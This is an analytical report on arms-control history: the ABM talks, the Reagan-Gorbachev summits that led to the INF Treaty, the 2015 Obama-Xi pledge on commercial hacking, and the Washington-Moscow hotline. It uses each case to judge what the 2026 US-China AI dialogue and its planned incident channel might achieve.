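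The cost of missile defence gave both governments a reason to consider limiting it. Kosygin told the British that he did not want to develop ABMs because they were expensive. The Soviet programme had progressed irregularly, which American officials took as a sign of technical trouble, according to *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967). The Soviet Union eventually installed 64 interceptors around Moscow, about half the number it had planned. A US missile defence survived in the Senate by one vote in 1969.

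The missile balance best explains the timing. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based long-range missiles in 1967, when the Soviet Union had far fewer. A freeze that year would have made the Soviet disadvantage permanent. By the time the talks opened in late 1969, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and a freeze would now preserve rough equality. The American decision to build a missile defence may also have helped, since Gromyko's offer came three days after the Senate voted to fund it. Soviet leaders who doubted their own system could now trade it for limits on a more advanced American one.

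The scientists' argument best explains why the two governments gave up almost all missile defences, which Kosygin had considered more humane than offensive missiles. Parity and cost do not explain that choice, because the governments could have cut offensive missiles or built cheap defences instead. The argument seems to have shaped the terms of the agreement once the missile balance had made both governments willing to reach one. If AI follows the same pattern, experts in Track II talks may have more influence on the terms of an agreement than on when governments want one.

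### The two meetings compared

| | Vienna, 1961 | Glassboro, 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Months of notice, but no agenda | Days of notice, after months of messages about missile defence |
| Main topic | Control of Berlin | Limits on missiles and missile defences |
| Soviet aim | To make Kennedy concede | To press Johnson on the Middle East and Vietnam |
| Point of accord | A neutral Laos | None on arms |
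| Follow-up | Deadline for a treaty with East Germany | Arms talks announced a year later |

Kennedy had far more time to prepare than Johnson, but he went to Vienna without knowing that Khrushchev planned to force a decision on Berlin. Johnson's staff knew Kosygin's objections from the British notes and could answer the main one. At Glassboro, Rusk and Gromyko discussed the spread of nuclear weapons while the leaders talked, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Their governments signed a treaty on that subject the following year.

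The topics differed even more. In Berlin, one side could gain only if the other lost, so explaining their positions clearly mainly showed the leaders how far apart they were. An arms race in missile defence would have cost both governments money and might have left both less safe. Johnson and Kosygin could fail to agree in June 1967 without making the problem worse, and their officials could return to it later. Khrushchev's six-month deadline on Berlin, by contrast, gave Kennedy a reason to spend that time preparing for war. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not discuss a direct telephone link between their capitals, although the idea was already circulating in Washington, and their governments set up a hotline only after the Cuban crisis.

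## Geneva 1985 and Reykjavik 1986: the meetings before the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and in Reykjavik in October 1986. In Geneva they declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. In Reykjavik they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but left without an agreement. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Both governments' notes of the talks are now public, as are notes of what Gorbachev told the Politburo.

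### What each leader believed before Geneva

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, some of them based in space. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, saw it as preparation for an American first strike, which even an imperfect defence would make less risky. In a letter of June 1985 he called the planned systems "attack space weapons". Reagan had already written that he was struck by this view of SDI, according to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005).

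Reagan had some warning that the Soviets really feared an attack. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had told its agents to look for signs of a surprise attack and that the exercise had caused alarm. Historians disagree about how serious the alarm was. Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended one. In his memoirs he wrote that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States.

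Reagan also had fears, and told Gorbachev in Geneva that Americans worried less about war than about the Soviet Union becoming strong enough to deliver an ultimatum. Gorbachev suspected that Washington wanted to wreck the Soviet economy through an arms race. He warned Reagan not to mistake his interest in better relations for weakness.

### Two days in Geneva

The American notes, in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026), show how little the leaders' assurances achieved. Each leader wanted the other to rely on his word alone, and neither would. Reagan promised to share any missile defence with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev replied that the Americans did not believe the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and asked why he should believe Reagan. The next day he asked, with some emotion, why Reagan would not accept that the Soviet Union would never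 attack. Reagan said he could not ask Americans to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence.

Reagan also offered to open American laboratories so that Soviet scientists could see that SDI was purely defensive. Gorbachev would open Soviet laboratories only to verify a ban on space weapons. He did not want to supervise research towards such weapons, because researchers might find things they had not expected. He also warned that SDI would need so much automation that computers would make the important decisions while political leaders sat in bunkers.

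Gorbachev had told Reagan that a Soviet scientist thought the reason for SDI was the $600 billion to $1 trillion it would bring in military spending. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev came to see SDI as Reagan's personal conviction, probably rooted in a horror of nuclear war. Reagan saw that Gorbachev's fear of weapons in space was sincere. The two men understood each other's reasons better, but their positions on SDI were no closer.

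### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

The joint statement of 21 November, published by the Reagan Library (1985), says that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side will seek military superiority. The leaders also called for early progress on halving their nuclear arms and on an interim agreement on medium-range missiles, and promised regular meetings between their foreign ministers.

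None of this required either government to give up a weapon. The statement set no deadline for the cuts and did not specify which weapons to count. It did not mention SDI or define superiority, so Gorbachev could call the programme a breach of the statement and Reagan could deny it. Neither leader conceded anything by agreeing to the best-known sentence, since Reagan had said much the same in speeches for years and Gorbachev told him in Geneva that he agreed.

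The sentence was still useful to Gorbachev, who stressed it at home and said less about the quarrel over SDI. A resolution of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, translated in a DTIC document, called this mutual understanding extremely important. Gorbachev and Reagan repeated the sentence in Moscow in 1988, in a statement reproduced by Alpha History. Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France endorsed it again in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and its leaders then made repeated nuclear threats. The principle has lasted, but a government that accepts it can still use the fear of nuclear war.

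### Preparing for different meetings

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. A secret American response dismissed this as "largely propaganda", according to the National Security Archive. In September, with the arms talks stuck, he suggested a quick meeting in Iceland or London.

American officials badly misjudged what Gorbachev wanted. On 4 October he told his staff to prepare proposals with "breakthrough potential" that took account of American security interests. That same day, an expert on Reagan's National Security Council predicted that Gorbachev would be coy and undecided. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) presents the two documents together. Ken Adelman, Reagan's arms control director, told Klein that officials had expected little more than a photo opportunity. Gorbachev had announced his goal publicly nine months earlier, but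 American officials had no good way to tell that he meant it.

Gorbachev's motives were mixed, however. He later reminded the Politburo that the plan had been to reach an agreement or, failing that, to use the meeting for "unmasking American positions".

### The offers at Reykjavik

Gorbachev opened on Saturday morning, 11 October, with a package of proposals, according to the National Security Archive's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Reykjavik* (1986). Both sides would halve their strategic arms, the long-range weapons that could hit each other's territory. They would remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe, and Moscow would stop asking to count British and French nuclear forces. They would freeze missiles with ranges under 1,000 kilometres and negotiate on them later. In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise to stay in the 1972 ABM Treaty for at least ten years and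 to confine work on space weapons to the laboratory. He also wanted talks on a complete nuclear test ban. He said he would accept any verification necessary, including on-site inspection.

Reagan welcomed much of this but objected that the Soviet Union could keep medium-range missiles in Asia and move them west. That afternoon he offered a limit of 100 warheads for each side in Europe and 100 in Asia. When asked whether he would accept none in Europe if they solved the Asian problem, he said yes. The State Department record also shows Gorbachev handing Reagan a sheet of figures and proposing to cut every category of strategic weapon in half, which would avoid years of argument over sublimits. Reagan again offered to share SDI, but Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even sell his country milk factories.

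Experts worked through the night under Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the Soviet General Staff. By morning they had outlined a 50 per cent cut. On Sunday the leaders agreed that the Soviet Union would keep 100 medium-range warheads in Asia and that the United States could keep 100 on its own territory.

That left missile defence. In the final session the two sides exchanged drafts covering ten years, which the State Department record gives in full.

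| | Soviet draft | Final American draft |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Not for ten years | Not for ten years |
| Work on missile defence | No testing in space; laboratory work allowed | Research, development and testing that the treaty permits |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic arms | Halve strategic arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all strategic arms | Eliminate all ballistic missiles |
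| After ten years | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise |

The leaders could probably have resolved the difference over which weapons to eliminate. Reagan said it would be fine with him if they got rid of all nuclear weapons. But they could not agree on the limit on research.

### The collapse over the laboratory

Gorbachev noticed that the American draft did not mention laboratories and asked whether this was deliberate. Reagan said it was. The meaning of "permitted by the treaty" was in dispute, because Reagan had acknowledged in Geneva that his government had more than one interpretation of the ABM Treaty, and under one of them the United States could test space-based defences. Gorbachev wanted to rule out such tests before he gave up the missiles that could overwhelm those defences.

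Reagan had promised the American public that he would not give up SDI, and he asked Gorbachev to accept the draft as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that it was a matter of principle. The Soviet transcript ends with Reagan saying that he did not know when they would have another chance like this. Savranskaya and Blanton note that the American transcript omits this remark.

With hindsight, Reagan gave up a great deal to protect tests that were mostly years away, and the United States never built the space-based shield he had in mind. Gorbachev also insisted on more than he needed, since his scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat such a shield cheaply. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at sites on the ground, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula by then.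 That seems too strong, since he still wanted to ban tests in space, but the gap was narrower than it had looked in Reykjavik. More preparation might have revealed this.

Jack Matlock, a member of the American delegation, thought Gorbachev had made a "strategic error" in Geneva by not asking Reagan to put his promise to share SDI in writing. If Reagan had refused, Gorbachev would have learned that the offer was empty. If Reagan had agreed, Washington would have come under pressure to keep the promise. Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the promise, but he could have tested it with little risk.

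### The verdict of failure

The two leaders looked disappointed in photographs of them leaving, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, sounded downcast when he spoke to reporters. Gorbachev was more cheerful in public, and on the flight home he told his aides that he was now "even more of an optimist".

Two days later, Gorbachev spoke less graciously about Reagan to the Politburo. According to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), he accused Reagan of "extreme primitivism, a caveman outlook and intellectual impotence". He also said the talks had moved nuclear disarmament to a new level. His colleagues agreed that Moscow should offer its proposals only as a package.

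Officials in Washington began to back away from the Reykjavik proposals. A presidential directive of 3 November kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out what Reagan had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The heads of the armed forces objected that eliminating the missiles would require much more money for conventional forces. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, then weakened Reagan and forced out some of his advisers. By the end of 1986, most of the proposals had no prospect of becoming a treaty soon.

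### What survived in the INF Treaty

The proposals on medium-range missiles did survive, and the INF Treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987 went further than they had gone in Reykjavik.

| Issue | Reykjavik, October 1986 | INF Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles in Europe | None | None |
| Medium-range missiles elsewhere | 100 warheads each | None |
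| Shorter-range missiles, 500 to 1,000 km | Freeze, then negotiate | None |
| British and French forces | Left out | Left out |
| Inspection | Accepted in principle | On-site, for 13 years |
| Link to missile defence | Part of one package | None |

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Both countries could keep the missiles' nuclear explosives and guidance systems, and the missiles had carried only a small part of the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

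Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors visited the sites to check it. They watched the missiles being destroyed and could then make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Inspectors from each country also lived beside a missile factory in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and monitored what left the gates. At Votkinsk, the American inspectors had to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one with a similar first stage. The complete ban made inspection easier because finding even one banned missile would prove a violation, whereas a limit of 100 warheads would have required inspectors to count every missile.

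Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

### Why Gorbachev separated INF from missile defence

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. The Politburo had rejected this idea in October. Yegor Ligachev, a senior member, said then that he had considered separating the missiles from SDI but feared that "Europe would slip away". Many West Europeans wanted the missiles gone, and as long as SDI blocked an agreement, Moscow could hope that they would press Reagan.

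By February this had not worked. Reagan had kept SDI, and some allied governments were more worried that he had nearly bargained away the weapons that protected them. Gorbachev was also less afraid of the programme. That month the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that SDI would be an expensive failure and that arms cuts should not wait for it. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him to split up the package. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and they would stay in place until the two sides had a deal.

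The separation partly restored an earlier position, because the Geneva statement had already endorsed the idea of an interim INF agreement. Gorbachev may have delayed the treaty by a few months by tying everything together in Reykjavik. But the meeting also settled, in two days, several questions that had blocked negotiators for years, including how to treat British and French forces. Wilson and Howard credit it with pushing forward negotiations on both medium-range and strategic arms in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*.

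### Trust, money, conviction and missiles

The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler gives much of the credit to trust. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he argues that Reagan and Gorbachev formed a bond by meeting in person, which helped each read the other's signals correctly. The transcripts provide some support for this. Gorbachev said in Geneva that when they made decisions in future, each would have an image of the other in mind.

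His outburst after Reykjavik is evidence against it, though he may have been trying to sound tough in front of colleagues. The treaty also shows the limits of trust. Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust but verify" in Reykjavik, and both governments then insisted on inspectors. Gorbachev may have come to believe that Reagan would not attack, which would have made it easier to stop worrying about SDI, but because of the inspectors he did not have to rely on Reagan's word about the missiles. Reagan himself had pointed out in Geneva that personal trust was a weak basis because he and Gorbachev "might not always be here".

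Economic strain gave Gorbachev a strong reason to want an agreement. He told the Politburo that the main benefit of success in Reykjavik would have been better conditions for economic development. Yet at the same session he said that they should not touch the defence budget, and scrapping medium-range missiles would save little. The Soviet economy had also been in trouble under his predecessors, who did not make these concessions.

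Gorbachev's convictions explain the concessions better than the Soviet budget does. An older Soviet leader with the same budget might well have kept the missiles. In private meetings before Reykjavik, where he had no American audience to impress, Gorbachev repeatedly told his staff that the goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons, and he argued for respecting American interests when some colleagues were uneasy about making concessions.

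Western deployment best explains why the first treaty covered intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, in the 1970s. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. The Soviets refused, then walked out of the talks when the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983. Once those missiles were in place, Moscow could get rid of them only by giving up the SS-20s. The deployment worked as a credible signal of Western resolve, but it also added to Soviet fears of a surprise attack. It does not explain why Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Reagan did.

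The summits mattered because they let Gorbachev, who was already willing to make concessions, show this to a US government that doubted it. If he had wanted to keep his missiles, a friendlier conversation in Reykjavik would probably not have changed his mind.

### Whether the comparison with AI holds

Commentators on the 2026 summits have cited these meetings. Before Trump went to Beijing, a Stimson Center essay described the summits of 1985 to 1987 as crucial in turning distrust into trust. After the visit, a Cipher Brief article recalled Reykjavik, called Reagan and Gorbachev "great friends", and suggested that Trump and Xi could make a historic AI deal. The Politburo notes do not describe a friendship in October 1986. Reagan and Gorbachev also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and told their own officials so. There is no comparable evidence that Trump or Xi wants to give up advanced AI.

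The subjects of the negotiations differ even more. A government can list its missiles, photograph them and cut them up in front of witnesses, whereas anyone who has an AI model's file can copy it in minutes. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a dangerous model or running an ordinary service. The United States and the Soviet Union could also give up medium-range missiles without losing much, because their long-range missiles could hit the same targets.

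Reagan and Gorbachev also had experienced negotiators. American and Soviet officials had discussed medium-range missiles on and off since 1981 and had already exchanged draft treaties. When the leaders needed a text in Reykjavik, Nitze and Akhromeev could work on one overnight. The SI Dialogue has no drafts or named experts.

Ownership is another difficulty. Private companies built many of the American missiles, but the government owned them and could order their destruction, whereas the most advanced AI models belong to companies that earn money from them. Even in 1987, the US government dropped its own demand for inspections at almost any site, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors inside American defence plants. AI companies would have similar objections, and Congress might have to pass a law before the government could overrule them. The Chinese government has more power over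 its companies, but it too would be restricting products it wants to succeed.

The dispute over SDI is a closer parallel to AI than the missiles are. Nobody could predict the results of the research, which one side called defensive and the other offensive. The leaders argued about what counted as research and whether laboratory visits would reassure anyone, and they never agreed. They got a treaty only by leaving SDI out of it. Trump and Xi could likewise set aside frontier research and chips and begin with something narrower. But Gorbachev was willing to leave SDI out because he had come to believe it would not work, and neither Washington nor Beijing can assume that the other's AI will not work.

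## The 2015 Obama-Xi promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The promise created no legal obligation and, unlike the INF Treaty, came with no inspectors. Like the AI talks of 2026, it involved the United States and China and an activity that outsiders find hard to see. Security researchers counted about 90 per cent fewer Chinese intrusions in mid-2016 than two years before, but the decline had begun more than a year before the promise. By 2018 American officials were saying the theft had resumed.

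### The dispute over trade secrets

American officials accepted that governments, including their own, hack each other for national security. They objected to Chinese hackers stealing from private companies to help Chinese competitors. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* cites an independent commission's estimate that theft of intellectual property, by hacking and other means, cost the United States more than $300 billion a year, and that China was responsible for 50 to 80 per cent of it.

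*Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, dates the start of the public argument to early 2013. That February, FireEye researchers traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. China's Foreign Ministry called such accusations irresponsible. Obama planned to raise the matter with Xi in June, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying weakened his position, and Beijing accused Washington of hypocrisy.

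In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania charged five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398, the first time the United States had brought criminal charges against known state hackers. The alleged victims were five companies and a trade union. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company. Another allegedly took cost data and lawyers' letters from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld during a trade dispute. The unit also allegedly assigned an officer to build a "secret" database on the iron and steel industries for a Chinese state company.

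The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but the charges showed Beijing how much American investigators could trace, down to the names of individual hackers.

### The threat of sanctions

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let his government freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August, Fortune (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that officials were drafting "unprecedented economic sanctions" against Chinese companies and individuals. One official told the Post that sanctions would be a way to tell China "enough is enough", according to The Hill's *WH drafting possible sanctions against China for hacks*. Xi was due in Washington in September for his first state visit.

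Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. According to a second report in Fortune (2015), the two sides reached "substantial agreement" on several points after all-night talks, and the administration reportedly put the sanctions on hold. About a week before the visit, Obama also told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

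### What "knowingly support" and "intent" left open

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other private business data, with the aim of giving companies or whole industries a competitive advantage.

The word "knowingly" meant a government was not responsible for hackers it did not know about. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), but said he hoped Xi would show that the state was not sponsoring the thefts and would act on any it learned of. Outsiders often could not tell who was sponsoring a hacker. The groups FireEye followed included military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers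 and criminals, and its researchers doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree.

Intent was even harder to establish. Suppose a hacker working for the Chinese government copies navigation software from an American company. If the air force uses it to guide missiles, the theft is ordinary spying, which the promise allows, but if a state-owned company uses it in a new airliner, the theft breaks the promise. Investigators can often see which files a hacker took but not who used them afterwards. FireEye's researchers gave navigation technology as an example of this problem. Segal and Laskai note that the promise might not protect defence contractors at all. American complaints about Chinese companies copying AI models raise a similar question of who directed the copying and why.

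Xi's statement at the news conference was broader. Through an interpreter, he said the two governments would not engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", and he did not mention commercial advantage.

The agreement set no penalty and named nobody to decide whether a government had broken it. Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" He also said he could still impose sanctions for both past and future hacking.

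### The ministerial dialogue and the wider norm

The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations and to report back on the results. They would hold a ministerial dialogue before the end of 2015 and then twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side was responding. If a request ran into trouble, officials could escalate it over a hotline. A separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for state behaviour online.

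This plan was more detailed than the one for the SI Dialogue in 2026. The fact sheet named the secretary of homeland security and the attorney general as the American chairs, and listed the Chinese ministries that would attend, including those responsible for police and state security. The September 2026 texts name no agencies.

The second round of the dialogue took place in June 2016. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* quotes an American official as saying it went well. China sent senior leaders even though the secretary of homeland security had withdrawn because of a mass shooting in Orlando.

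China made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada, and joined the rest of the Group of 20 (G20) major economies in accepting a statement against commercial hacking. The Group of Seven, which does not include China, issued a similar statement. Beijing had now endorsed the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit several times, after rejecting it before 2015.

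### FireEye's count of intrusions

The most detailed public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye's 2016 study. FireEye reviewed the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It identified the groups by clues such as hacking tools, language settings, working hours and choice of victims, and counted a "compromise" whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients and its monitoring services.

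FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. More than 70 intrusions were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. Between September 2015 and June 2016, it saw only 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

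The researchers dated the start of the decline to mid-2014. They also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

Emptywheel, a national security blog, pointed out at the time that victims may not discover an intrusion for months or years, so the count for recent months can rise later. Suppose hackers enter ten networks every month, and victims discover five of the intrusions immediately and the other five after a year. A researcher counting today would find ten a month until a year ago and five a month since then, although the hackers had not slowed down.

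Late discovery probably explains only part of the fall. To account for a drop of 90 per cent, nine out of ten recent intrusions would still have to be undiscovered. The decline had also been under way for two years, which gave many victims time to notice. The National Security Agency (NSA) does not depend on FireEye's customers for its information, and one of its officials, Rob Joyce, said in November 2018 that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters, even as he accused China of breaking the agreement.

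A bigger problem is that FireEye counted intrusions whether or not they broke the promise. Its total included attacks on public bodies as well as companies, and intrusions by hackers looking for military secrets as well as commercial ones. Even when the victim was a company, researchers often saw hackers steal passwords or install "back doors" for later use without seeing them take any other data. In April and May 2016, for example, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, but FireEye observed no data theft. The count also does not measure the value of what hackers stole, and one set of engine designs could be worth more than the contents of 50 other networks.

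For these reasons, the data are good evidence that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer of the networks FireEye could observe. They cannot show how much commercial theft remained or whether the government had ordered it. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word, but the Obama administration said it was still assessing the matter.

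### American findings that theft had resumed

In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. By mid-2018 the security firm CrowdStrike had reported more frequent Chinese state hacking, and FireEye said that some inactive groups had become active again. In November 2018 the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, said China's commitment "has not been kept".

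The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) collects this evidence and also describes APT10, a group that broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. A hacker who enters one such company may be able to reach many of its clients, so the count of intrusions could stay low while the number of victims rose.

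Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The trade office was defending tariffs it had already imposed on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. It discussed at length an October 2018 indictment of Chinese intelligence officers and hackers accused of stealing aircraft engine technology from 13 companies, but most of that hacking predated the 2015 promise. It also cited a survey in which 68 per cent of security professionals named China as the leading source of attacks, which measures their impressions rather than a change over time. The Boyusec defendants worked for a private company, so their hacking broke the promise only if the government had carried it out through them or knowingly supported it.

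Joyce's account is more persuasive because he acknowledged the earlier improvement. He said compliance was "not black and white", but that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. MeriTalk's *Joyce* quotes him as saying that he did not know "that a switch was flipped", and that Chinese behaviour had eroded over the past year. By his account, the improvement lasted about two years after the promise.

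### Why the intrusions fell

The order of events rules out the simplest explanation, that hacking fell because the presidents agreed to stop it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi sets out his campaign against corruption |
| February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new party group on internet security |
| April 2014 | More than 70 active intrusions in FireEye's count |
| May 2014 | American charges against five army officers |
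| Mid-2014 | Intrusions begin a sustained fall |
| August 2015 | Reports of planned American sanctions |
| September 2015 | The Obama-Xi promise |
| December 2015 | China reorganises its military cyber forces |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five active intrusions |

American pressure fits these dates fairly well, because the decline in hacking began soon after the indictment. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it seems to have led Beijing to make the promise. Meng went to Washington when sanctions looked likely, and the administration then held them back. Obama could still impose them, which gave Beijing a reason to keep its word, so the promise and the threat are hard to treat as separate causes. Kevin Mandia of FireEye credited several causes, including the sanctions threat, and said "they all contributed".

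Chinese reforms could also have reduced hacking without any American pressure. Xi wanted tighter control over the army and was punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. An officer who hacked for a friendly company after work would have been an obvious target. But the steel database suggests that some commercial work was official, since Unit 61398 had assigned it. The main reorganisation of the cyber forces came in December 2015, too late to explain the first year and a half of the decline in hacking, though units may have changed their behaviour in anticipation of it.

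The most cynical explanation is that China had only got better at hiding its hackers. Segal and Laskai describe the possibility that Beijing was already moving commercial spying from the army's "relatively noisy" hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. If so, Xi could present a planned change as a concession. By 2018 experts were reporting that Chinese hackers used generic tools that left few identifiable traces.

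FireEye's 2016 findings give this explanation only limited support. The researchers saw no coordinated change in methods. One group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, and another replaced its tools only after a published report exposed them. But the researchers could not rule out a wider move to secrecy, because they would not have seen any group that had hidden itself completely.

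Segal and Laskai also suggest that China may have cut back sincerely, then changed its mind after Trump's tariffs and investment restrictions left it with less to gain from honouring the agreement. They note that as Chinese hacking fell in the United States in 2015, it increased in other regions, particularly Southeast Asia. That pattern suggests Beijing was protecting its relations with Washington and had not given up hacking.

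### Whether the promise worked

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the deal "short-lived and unenforceable". Kimmel argues that neither government trusts the other to judge "intent", and expects the same problem with each side's plans for frontier AI. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) concluded that the deal appeared to work only "for a short period".

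Washington also made a concession by shelving sanctions that were nearly ready. Nobody can know whether they would have reduced theft more than the promise did. If Beijing was only moving its hackers to another ministry, it avoided punishment while giving up almost nothing.

Others can reply that even two years of reduced hacking was worth having, and that Washington gave up little for the promise because it could still impose sanctions later. The promise also gave American officials a standard that China had publicly accepted, whereas before 2015 they were asking Beijing to follow an American rule. In 2018 Sessions could accuse China of breaking its promise, and Britain, Australia and Canada could cite similar promises China had made to them.

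The promise did not start the decline in intrusions, but together with the threat of sanctions it probably helped keep them low until relations worsened. The norm did not stop the hacking from returning, though it remained a basis for complaint.

Kimmel is right that the promise was unenforceable, and even the American government had no single position on whether China had broken it. In July 2018, months after the trade office had alleged a violation, the State Department said it was still "monitoring" China's adherence and might seek further dialogue (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). A promise is easier to judge when it concerns something both governments can observe. The 2015 agreement included such a promise, to give timely answers to requests for help, and both sides would know when a request was sent and when the answer arrived.

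## Hotlines and the planned AI incident channel

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By early December they had not said who would staff it or what would count as an incident. The United States has had a direct line to Moscow since 1963, and both sides used it effectively during the Middle East war of June 1967. Its lines to Beijing have been less reliable, because Chinese officials have left calls unanswered in several crises.

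### What the two governments have announced

The United States proposed the channel at the New York talks before the summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal covered AI incidents that count as threats to national security. Officials at the talks also discussed sharing information about AI risks, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News). But each government's published text covers the agreement on the channel in one sentence.

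In his speech of 10 November, Scott Bessent said either country could use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). It is unclear whether a government that had found an intruder in its networks could also use the channel to ask the other for an explanation.

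Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted. Neither government has said what a warning must contain or how the receiving country should respond. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel, and there appears to have been no later announcement that the channel is working.

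The Trump administration has been clearer about what it opposes than about what it wants. After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The administration should be able to accept a hotline that only carries warnings, since it does not restrict what either country builds.

### The Washington-Moscow hotline

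Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Khrushchev's first settlement offer took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy through the American embassy in Moscow. Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their messages to a telegraph runner, according to an article in the national security law publication Lawfare. Partly to save time, Khrushchev used Moscow radio to announce that he would withdraw the missiles.

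The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963. It carried written messages between teleprinters rather than voice calls, though Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the AI channel to a Cold War "red telephone". Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which reduced the risk of mishearing and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour, often by sending passages from books.

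Moscow and Washington first used their hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin told Lyndon Johnson that the Soviet Union would work for a ceasefire and that he hoped the United States would do the same. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days, less than three weeks before they met at Glassboro.

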